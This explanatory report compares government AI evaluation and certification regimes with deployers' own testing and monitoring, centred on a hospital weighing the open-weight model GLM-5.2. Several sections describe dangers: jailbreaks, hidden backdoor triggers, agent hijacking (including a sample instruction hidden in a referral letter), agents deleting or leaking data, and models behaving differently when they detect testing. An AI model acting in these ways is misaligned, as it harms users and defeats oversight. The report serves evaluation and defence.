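# Central Certification and Deployers' Own Judgment as Grounds for Trusting AI Models

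## What does it mean to trust an AI model on a certificate or on one's own testing?

An organisation that wants to use an AI model, perhaps to draft a hospital's discharge letters or answer a bank's customers, has to decide whether the model is safe enough. It can look for an official test report or certificate from a body that neither built the model nor plans to use it. Or it can run its own trial, observe how the model performs and ask other users about their experience. Both approaches take time and money and leave some dangers undetected.

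An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusted while processing large amounts of data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work or product. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. These models are called open-weight.

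Suppose the hospital is considering GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 750 billion weights from the Beijing company Z.ai. It could run the model on its own servers, so that no patient data left the building. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing unit, published an assessment of the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, comparing it with earlier leading models from the United States and China (CAISI, 2026). The assessment used both CAISI's own tests and self-reported results from Z.ai. Its scope did not include discharge letters. The chip maker NVIDIA, which lists GLM-5.2 in its online catalogue, tells users to test the model further on data from their own use before they deploy it.

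So the hospital has something official in hand, but no certificate, and the difference matters.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and licence

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people who work on AI oversight use critical terms such as auditing, evaluation and assurance interchangeably so often that the terms risk losing their meaning.

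CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves without implying a verdict. A high score on hacking tasks may be a reason for some deployers to refuse the model but not for others.

An audit has a wider scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The nearest thing in AI is probably the review by METR, an independent evaluation group, of the developer Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that this review analysed evidence, whereas CAISI's earlier evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek generated facts, and finds it odd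 that so many writers conflate the two, since they require different skills. The METR review also relied on material that Anthropic kept private, so outsiders had to take part of its reasoning on trust.

Much of what researchers call an AI audit would not pass as one in aviation or accounting. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the research literature, says an audit must have independent auditors, systematically follow a standard or certification, and examine the whole system and its risks. Fewer than 5% of the studies it reviewed cite an established standard or certification, and about two thirds of the "audits" are concepts or proposals. The review attributes this to the field being young, which seems fair, but a hospital that reads the word "audited" in a sales brochure should still ask what standard was used.

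Certification is a statement by a body other than the developer or deployer that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. American hospitals are already familiar with the federal programme that certifies electronic health record software.

A licence is a government's permission to do something that is illegal without it. The doctors who sign the discharge letters hold one. (The copyright terms under which a developer publishes its model's weights are also called a "licence", but in an unrelated sense.) The proposed US FRONTIER Act would require private assessors, called independent verification organisations, to get a licence before they could review AI developers.

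### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to a particular version of a thing, measured against a particular standard, on a particular date. All three can slip.

Certificates and test results go out of date fastest when the developer keeps control of the model. Developers adjust their models and the software around them, and users find new uses for them. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically once the underlying assumptions no longer hold. Open-weight models are more stable in this one respect, because a downloaded file stays the same until someone changes it. A result for the published GLM-5.2 holds for an exact copy, at least when the copy runs with the same surrounding software, but not for one that a supplier has since trained further on medical text.

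Certification standards can change too, as a recent rule for the health record programme shows. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs this voluntary programme, presents its rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), as a way to cut burdens on software developers. Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains how the rule affects AI. From January 2025, suppliers whose certified software included a predictive tool, for example one that warns of sepsis, had to tell users 31 facts about it, including its source of funding, its training data and its measured performance. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The certification will keep the same federal name, but a hospital that relied on it to get those facts will have to require them in its purchase contract.

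ONC proposed dropping the requirement because clinicians rarely opened the information during care and compiling it discouraged investment. A large majority of commenters opposed the change, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety staff. Both observations can be true, since some users may rely on a standard that others never notice.

Some certificates vouch for how a deployer judges AI models rather than for the models themselves. In December 2026 the American College of Radiology announced an accreditation programme that it will try out at ten sites in early 2027. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the assessors will look at how a radiology facility chooses, tests, monitors and governs its AI tools. The Joint Commission, a health care standards group, also has an AI certification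 for health organisations. Its leaders told Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, that they designed it for small rural clinics as much as for large hospital systems. A facility could hold this kind of certificate and still be running a bad model that its sound procedures had not yet caught.

### What a deployer's own judgment consists of

A deployer's own evaluation starts before purchase. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) covers a November 2026 conference talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a nonprofit that collects reports of problems with medical devices. He said hospitals should ask whether a device solves a problem their staff actually have, and whose data was used to build and test it. He wants suppliers to disclose this in something like a nutrition label. For GLM-5.2 that label would be nearly blank,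 because NVIDIA's page gives "Undisclosed" for the size, collection and labelling of the training data and for how the testing data was obtained.

That makes the trial, called local validation, more important. The deployer tests the model on its own data, users and tasks. Our hospital might take several hundred past discharges, have the model write the letters, and ask doctors who know the cases to mark the errors in both the model's letters and those written by colleagues, without telling them which are which.

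Once the model is in use, the deployer monitors it. The usual safeguard is a person who checks the output, but Schabacker doubts how much protection that gives. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that an AI tool has read, but the look may be brief, so the hospital has to measure separately how often the clinician catches a serious mistake. It also has to decide beforehand who may switch the tool off and who can approve switching it back on.

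Monitoring produces an incident history, the record of a model's failures and near-failures in use. Its value depends on someone writing them down. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, has been running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them, so clinicians overturned more than half of the AI's decisions not to approve. Nonalgorithmic points out that we know this only because the agency kept a record of its reviews.

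The same records show the limits of learning from others. In the first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors without announcing it, so an insurer in another state considering one of those vendors would not have heard about them. Formal channels help. ECRI has expanded its network for reporting device problems to cover AI and has begun to receive reports. Schabacker also advises buyers to find out who else uses a device and whether those places resemble their own.

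Reputation, which a prospective user infers from ratings, downloads and word of mouth, is the weakest of these sources. A high download count shows that many people tried a model, but not what happened to them afterwards or whether any of them could have noticed a problem.

### Four kinds of danger

A model can be dangerous because of what it lets an attacker do, because someone planted harmful behaviour in it, because it occasionally does harm of its own accord, or because it is unsuited to the setting where it is used. This list is incomplete, since Brundage and colleagues also count theft of models and users' emotional dependence on AI. But these four dangers differ sharply in whom they harm, and so in who has a reason to look for them.

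GLM-5.2 shows how capability can help an attacker. For *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular ran the model on its own machines and tested it on small technical tasks, attack scenarios with several stages, and open-ended searches for weaknesses in real targets. The model did best on the small tasks, and solved three that took several steps of exploitation and a change of approach after a first failure. The usual defence is to train a model to refuse such requests, and a prompt that gets round the refusal is called a jailbreak. NIST (2026), the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, rated GLM-5.2 as potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but added that anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards. Even when the developer's defences were intact, skilled attackers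 given ten attempts got past them about half the time in tests cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

The attacker breaks into the network of some other company or hospital, so our hospital gains nothing by testing GLM-5.2 for this danger. If it did find the danger and turned the model down, the attacker could still download the same file.

Planted behaviour is likely to harm the deployer and its customers. The standard case is a hidden trigger, an input that sets off harmful behaviour in a model that otherwise behaves normally. A model that writes code for a bank might produce sound work for months, until a certain phrase turns up in a file and it adds a way in for whoever planted the trigger. That could be an employee of the developer, someone who slipped material into the training data, or someone who altered an open-weight model and republished it under a familiar name.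 The bank has every reason to test for the trigger, but it does not know which phrase to try. Agent hijacking is similar, except that the attacker leaves the model unchanged and hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read.

A model can also cause harm without an outside attacker. The risk grows when it works as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with access to files, email or payment systems. An agent tidying a bank's records might delete some it should have kept, or send a query containing customers' details to an outside service. Brundage and colleagues note that errors like these can hurt the user, the user's property or third parties. If a third party is harmed, the bank may never hear of it. Such behaviour may also be too rare to appear in a trial of a few hundred tasks. Some models can also tell a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly,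 an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, as the press release behind AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports. This weakens both official tests and a hospital's own pilot, though a pilot run quietly on live work gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

A model can be a poor fit for its setting without any malice or odd behaviour. Schabacker gives the example of medical technologies, whose performance can vary with a patient's skin colour, so evidence from one population may not carry over to another. A model that writes excellent discharge letters in English may leave out a dosage when the notes mix English and Spanish. Such errors harm the hospital's own patients, and the hospital could lose their trust and perhaps a lawsuit. Deployers have more reason and more opportunity to find poor fit than any of the other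 three dangers.

Even so, a deployer's interests can differ from those of the people its model affects. The vendors in the Medicare pilot earn part of their pay from the savings on refused treatments, so they may profit when their AI wrongly holds up a request and the patient has to wait. The party that knows the tool best therefore has a motive to leave that error uncorrected. When a bank's model turns away good borrowers, the bank loses some business, but the harm is greater for the borrowers, who can't buy the house.

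### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a dangerous model accepted as safe, and a false alarm is a safe model rejected as dangerous. Any claim that certifiers or deployers are better at catching dangerous models has to count both the share of dangerous models accepted and the share of safe models rejected, because either error alone is easy to eliminate. A certifier that rejected every model would never miss a dangerous one, and a hospital that accepted every model would never raise a false alarm. False alarms also harm people, such as patients who suffer a drug error that a rejected tool would have caught.

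An evaluation such as CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 leads to a miss or a false alarm only when a reader uses it to make a decision, and two hospitals can make opposite decisions from the same scores. This is a reason to follow Bogen's advice and settle, before running a test, which result would cause concern. Otherwise a buyer who already likes the model can explain away any result.

The errors are harder to count than to define, especially wrongful refusals. A wrongly approved model may eventually cause an incident that somebody traces back to it, but a wrongly refused model is never used, so nothing shows that it would have been fine. The Medicare pilot is unusual because clinicians reviewed the treatments the AI refused, which revealed its false alarms. The published percentages don't count the opposite error, treatments that the AI approved and a doctor would have turned down.

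Whether a model counts as dangerous can also depend on where it is used. If GLM-5.2 handles one hospital's notes well and garbles another's, a certifier that issues a single national verdict on its fitness for that work will be wrong about one of them. A single verdict on its usefulness to an attacker could in principle be right for everyone, because that is the same wherever the file is stored.

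## Who certifies or officially evaluates AI models today?

No government certifies that a general-purpose model such as GLM-5.2 is safe to use. The United States has a voluntary testing scheme, most of it secret, and a public evaluator that can't stop a release. A bill in Congress would have licensed assessors oversee the largest developers. European law penalises violations but leaves most testing to developers. China's system is the closest to a licence, but it covers only services offered to the public, and its tests mostly cover the content of the answers.

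| Regime (December 2026) | Who tests | What, and against which standard | What a bad result leads to | What a deployer can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Agencies led by the NSA | Hacking ability, against a classified threshold | A label; no power to block | Nothing official |
| CAISI reports | CAISI | Capabilities, security and safeguards; no pass mark | No direct consequence | The published reports |
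| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Licensed private assessors | The developer's control of catastrophic risk | Corrective action, fines, emergency orders | A summary and a redacted report |
| EU, general-purpose models | The developer; the Commission can check | Systemic risks | Restriction, withdrawal, fines | Some documentation |
| EU, high-risk products | The supplier, sometimes a notified body | Legal requirements on data, accuracy and oversight | No sale | CE mark, declaration, instructions |
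| China | The service provider, then regulators | Content of answers, with numerical pass marks | No public launch | A name on a public list |

### The classified benchmark in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking ability of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the director of the NSA makes the final decision on each model, which puts an intelligence agency in charge of assessing commercial AI. The agencies only had to consult NIST, CAISI's civilian parent body.

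Labelling a model as covered opens the way to a voluntary arrangement in which the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The label does not mean the model has failed anything. The arrangement aims to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, presumably by letting operators find their own weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. The 30-day limit looks like a compromise. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

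Under Section 3(c) of Trump's order, the scheme does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can legally stay out. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes tend to become an expected standard of care once much of an industry has joined. The firm also thinks a foreign developer's home government may object to the developer giving a model to the NSA, an American signals intelligence agency. That objection would hardly matter for GLM-5.2, since anyone, including the NSA, can download it.

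The terms of the arrangement are in a framework that officials finished by their August deadline but have not made public. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) found that the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

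Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued a few weeks later. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure. It withheld them despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office did supply an index, which lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

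There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because developers could train their models on questions they knew in advance, and a published ranking would show criminals which model to use. The reason for withholding seven pages on a voluntary procedure is less clear. A bank has no official way to find out whether the NSA has tested the model it is about to buy, or how the model scored.

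A bank can read CAISI's work, such as its July report on GLM-5.2. A poor result has no legal effect on the model or its developer. CAISI also chooses which models to write about, and two of those it has covered, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek, are Chinese models that anyone can download. A hospital comparing GLM-5.2 with a new American model may therefore find a government assessment of the first but only the developer's claims about the second.

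### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan want something with more force. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to developers of a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The duties grow with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years:

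- Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report on each new one by the time it releases the model. It must also tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or a loss of control, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also publish its procedures for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows them.
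- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO).

An IVO would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with changes in the technology. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

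The IVO then judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack by the model, or its escape from human control. This definition excludes most of the risks a hospital or bank would want to know about before signing a contract, such as the model leaving a dosage out of a patient's discharge letter.

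At least every six months, the IVO sends an assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must file its response with the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO learns something that overturns an earlier favourable finding, it has seven days to submit a supplementary report.

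An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model with a provisional order of up to 45 days, followed by a renewable final order of 90 days. Violating such an order can bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison. The maximum penalty for ordinary breaches of the assessment rules, such as denying the IVO access to records, is $1 million a day.

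The IVO assesses the developer by reviewing the company's procedures, governance, monitoring and response to the risks it has detected. It will presumably have to test some models to do that, and the bill refers in places to "models verified by the IVO", but the required report does not include a verdict on each model. A developer also does not have to wait for the next report to release a model, so it could start selling a new one the day after an assessment ends. In that respect, an IVO's report would resemble the American College of Radiology's planned accreditation of radiology facilities.

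A deployer could at least read the published version. The developer may remove trade secrets, security details and descriptions of its safeguards, but must describe and justify what it removes. A bank worried about agent hijacking would probably want the descriptions of safeguards, which may be missing.

The bill's penalties should make an IVO worry more about missing a danger than about raising a needless alarm. An IVO loses its licence if the models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. The bill has no matching penalty for needless alarms, so an IVO that warns about everything is fairly safe. Courts would add little pressure, since IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. However, developers choose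 their own IVOs and can look for a more relaxed one next time, which gives IVOs a reason to be lenient.

In early December 2026 the Act is still a proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a bill-tracking entry from September, lists it as introduced on 23 July and pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. That month Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed parts of the Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had never before supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. If the Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

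Even if the Act passed quickly, it would not help deployers soon. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to retain an IVO. If the Act became law in January 2027 and the Under Secretary took all 180 days, developers would have until about the middle of 2028 to retain an IVO, and the first reports would come perhaps six months later.

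### Anthropic's rival draft

Anthropic has been circulating a competing bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. It would also require outside evaluators, but they would register with the Commerce Department instead of earning a licence. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that evaluators would compete to sell the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Licensing under the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by setting minimum standards, although the Under Secretary would decide how strict they were.

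Under the draft, evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, the same as IVOs. The larger difference is in what happens after the report. Commerce would have to petition a federal court and prove its case before it could block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim adds that the court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to weigh how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

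Anthropic's draft guards against wrongful bans and accepts a higher chance that a dangerous model stays available. That is defensible if one expects the government to abuse an emergency power, and Hashim, though very critical of the draft, reads it as the work of a company that a capricious administration has already targeted. He also prefers its provisions on security at AI companies and on models that escape containment. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against wrongful bans too, because a developer can demand an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The order stays in force during the hearing, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would generally stay on sale until the court decided.

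After the criticism, Anthropic called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The lack of licensing drew as much criticism, and a rewrite limited to state laws would not change that.

### What a compute threshold leaves out

The whole FRONTIER Act depends on the figure of 10^26 operations. (The copy on Trahan's website prints it as "10✖26", apparently by mistake.) On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

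Whether the Act covers these models depends on what each total includes. The Act counts the original training run together with the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other substantial modifications. For example, a developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the main run and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning reaches the threshold with a sum of 1.1 × 10^26, though neither figure reaches it alone. If Anthropic's totals leave out reinforcement learning, or the computing behind an older model that a new one builds on, some of its models would be frontier models under the Act. If the totals include everything, most of the company's 2026 releases fall outside it.

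Anthropic would probably still be covered, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training one frontier model, and "most" leaves room for at least one. But some of its models might not be. The published procedures have to cover each frontier model, the release report is due only for frontier models, and the Secretary's emergency powers reach only frontier models and certain models derived from one already under an order. A model just below the threshold could be as good at hacking as one above it, and the developer could release it without a report. An IVO would already be reviewing the company but would have no clear duty to examine that model.

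The Under Secretary could not easily fix this, because the Act allows the threshold to be raised but not lowered. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms, more than larger training runs, have driven recent gains in capability. If that continues, developers will need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of capability. If the number needed halved each year, a capability that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would fall below the threshold in two years. Smaller companies can also stay under the threshold by training a modest model on the outputs of a much larger one, because the Act's description of what counts does not mention the operations spent on the larger model.

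The size thresholds leave a second gap, which matters more to the hospital considering GLM-5.2. Z.ai almost certainly has far less than $5 billion in revenue over three years, so it would not have to retain an IVO however capable its models became. An emergency order could name one of its models, but it would bind the developer and those acting together with it, and probably not a hospital or a criminal that already had a copy.

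### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold based on other criteria, such as its capabilities or number of business users. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by simulating attacks, reduce any risks found, and report serious incidents.

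Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers go far beyond CAISI's, but the Commission uses them after release and when it has a reason to investigate. Buyers cannot tell whether it has examined a model and found it acceptable or has never examined it.

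Deployers receive little documentation. Developers must give technical documentation to companies that build their models into other products, but the law exempts open-weight models without systemic risk if they have a genuinely open licence. The rules cover modified models even less. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A supplier that trains GLM-5.2 further on medical notes would rarely come close to that threshold, so a hospital using the result would have no right under these rules to a fresh evaluation of the version it would run.

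Products built for sensitive uses face separate requirements. The law classes AI that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers as high-risk, and the supplier has to meet standards for data quality, accuracy and human oversight before selling it. For most of these uses the supplier checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, so the mark is not independent certification.

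Certificates are issued by notified bodies, organisations that national governments designate to check products. They deal mainly with AI inside products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, and with some biometric systems. A supplier can't legally sell the product without a certificate, which the notified body can refuse or withdraw. Certificates last four or five years at most, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A tool that reads X-rays would usually go through this process, but a general-purpose model that drafts discharge letters might not be high-risk, depending on what the supplier claims it is for.

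The rules for high-risk products were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that suppliers and notified bodies would work from were not ready. Under the proposal, the rules would have applied by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and by August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A hospital whose supplier advertises conformity with the AI Act should ask which requirements the supplier means and who checked that they were met.

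### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The company first tests the service, using its own staff or a contractor, and then local officials examine the filing and try out the service. The company can't legally launch the service unless the filing succeeds.

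The technical standard behind the assessment, which a national standards committee first published in 2024, lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of privacy. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

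Neither the American nor the European rules include anything like that last figure, which stops a developer from passing the test with a model that refuses nearly everything. It limits how often a model may wrongly refuse questions, but regulators face no similar limit on wrongly rejecting models.

The test is a poor guide to the dangers that worry a foreign buyer because it mostly covers forbidden or harmful content. A model could do well on it and still be very useful to a hacker. The regulator publishes the names of the services that have completed their filing, but not their scores. The measures also exempt organisations that don't offer the service to the public, so a Chinese hospital that ran GLM-5.2 only for its own staff would have to judge the model for itself.

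### How hard did the assessor look?

An outside assessment of an AI developer can involve anything from a week of interviews to years of access to its computers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how thorough an assessment was, using a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and still rely heavily on what the developer tells them. Each higher level gives them more access to non-public information, and at level 4 they continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers now and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

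The scale would help a bank reading a redacted IVO report, because the bank could quickly see whether the assessor could have caught a lie. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this need by entitling IVOs to unredacted records and requiring them to describe any limits on their access. Neither the Act nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models would grade the result.

Deeper access does not improve the tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to are "notoriously difficult" to construct, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most. An auditor at level 4 could be certain that a developer had reported its test results honestly and still not know whether the tests would have caught a danger.

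## How do deployers judge models for themselves, and how well?

A deployer usually sees much less of a model than an auditor does, but it has a narrower question to answer. A hospital considering GLM-5.2 wants to know whether the model writes safe discharge letters from the hospital's own notes, with its own doctors checking them. A careful hospital would question the supplier, test the model on past cases, deliberately try to make it fail, introduce it on one ward, keep monitoring it, and make sure staff could go back to the old way of working.

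### What each step can reveal

The hospital can easily ask its supplier which version of GLM-5.2 it would get, whether anyone has altered the model since Z.ai published it, how the supplier tested it and on what kind of patients, and how much notice the supplier gives before changing anything. A vague answer is also informative, because some products contain models their buyers have never heard of. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

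The trial on past cases takes the most work. If the model redrafts 300 old discharge letters, and doctors spend ten minutes reviewing each new letter and ten on each original, the trial takes 100 hours of doctors' time. The hospital can then compare the model's error rate directly with its doctors'. It can also break the results down by ward or by the language of the notes to see whether the model does worse on some of them.

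The hospital learns much less about rare errors. Suppose the doctors find no dangerous mistakes in the model's 300 letters. A model that made such a mistake in 1% of its letters would still write 300 without one about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the hospital can be reasonably sure only that the rate is under 1%. At 20,000 letters a year, the model could still write nearly 200 dangerous letters.

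In an attack test, people try to make the model misbehave. A tester might hide a line in a referral letter telling the model to leave out the patient's allergies, or ask it for someone else's records. Such tests often expose faults in the hospital's own set-up, such as a model with access to every patient's file when it needs only one. Buyers of open-weight models may have to arrange these tests themselves. For *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the hosting company Ubicloud paid a testing firm, Superagent, to examine three such models. The study contrasts them with models like Claude Opus 4.8, which come with detailed safety reports.

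Deployers can miss problems they don't think to test for. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) mentions independent research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request touched on politically sensitive topics. A bank testing a coding assistant would have little reason to include such topics in its requests, so it could miss this flaw.

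Next the hospital puts the model on one ward. For the first few weeks the model might draft letters that nobody sends, so doctors can compare them with their own on live cases. After that the ward sends the model's letters once a doctor has approved them. This step mostly shows how closely the doctors read what they approve. The hospital can measure that by planting an error in a few drafts, counting how many of those drafts the doctors catch, and stopping the rest before they go out.

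Monitoring can detect when a model that was once good enough no longer is. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that nobody can permanently validate a prediction model, because patients and measuring methods differ between places and change over time. The same applies to a model that writes letters. The notes it works from can stop resembling those in the trial when a new ward opens or the pharmacy starts stocking a drug released after the model was trained. Doctors can catch this by marking a fresh sample of letters every month. The hospital should also rerun the original 300 cases whenever the supplier changes anything, to distinguish changes in the model from changes in the patients.

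All of this assumes that the hospital can stop using the model. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and told congressional investigators that it could switch away from them in most uses almost immediately. But one model was part of a larger system, and IANS reports that replacing it could take up to six months. A deployer that discovered a danger in such a model would have to keep using it until a replacement was ready or shut down the larger system. Switching the model off for a day during the one-ward trial is an easy way to find out how hard it would be to stop using it.

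### What bank regulators expect

No US regulator requires hospitals to take all these steps. Bank supervisors have gone further. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, known to bankers as SR 11-7, on the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused.

Even when a bank bought a model from an outside supplier, supervisors expected it to get evidence of how the supplier had built and tested the model, and then to validate its own use of it. Suppliers often keep their code secret, so the bank could rely on indirect methods, such as changing the inputs to see whether the output moved sensibly, or comparing the model with another one. The bank was also expected to check the model's results against what happened to its own customers, review each model at least once a year, and have a plan in case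 the supplier withdrew the product. SR 11-7 was only guidance, but examiners could criticise a bank that fell short of it.

The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several other documents the agencies rescinded at the same time, including 1997 advice on examining credit-scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main points of the earlier advice on bought models. A bank should understand a supplier's design, data and performance, have its own staff or an outside party validate the product, and keep monitoring it. It should also document any adjustments it makes to fit the model to its business. If the need is urgent, it can use a model before validating it, as long as it takes precautions such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

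The regulators have relaxed their approach, though. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say that not following it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. A bank that skips validation may therefore hear nothing from regulators until something has gone wrong.

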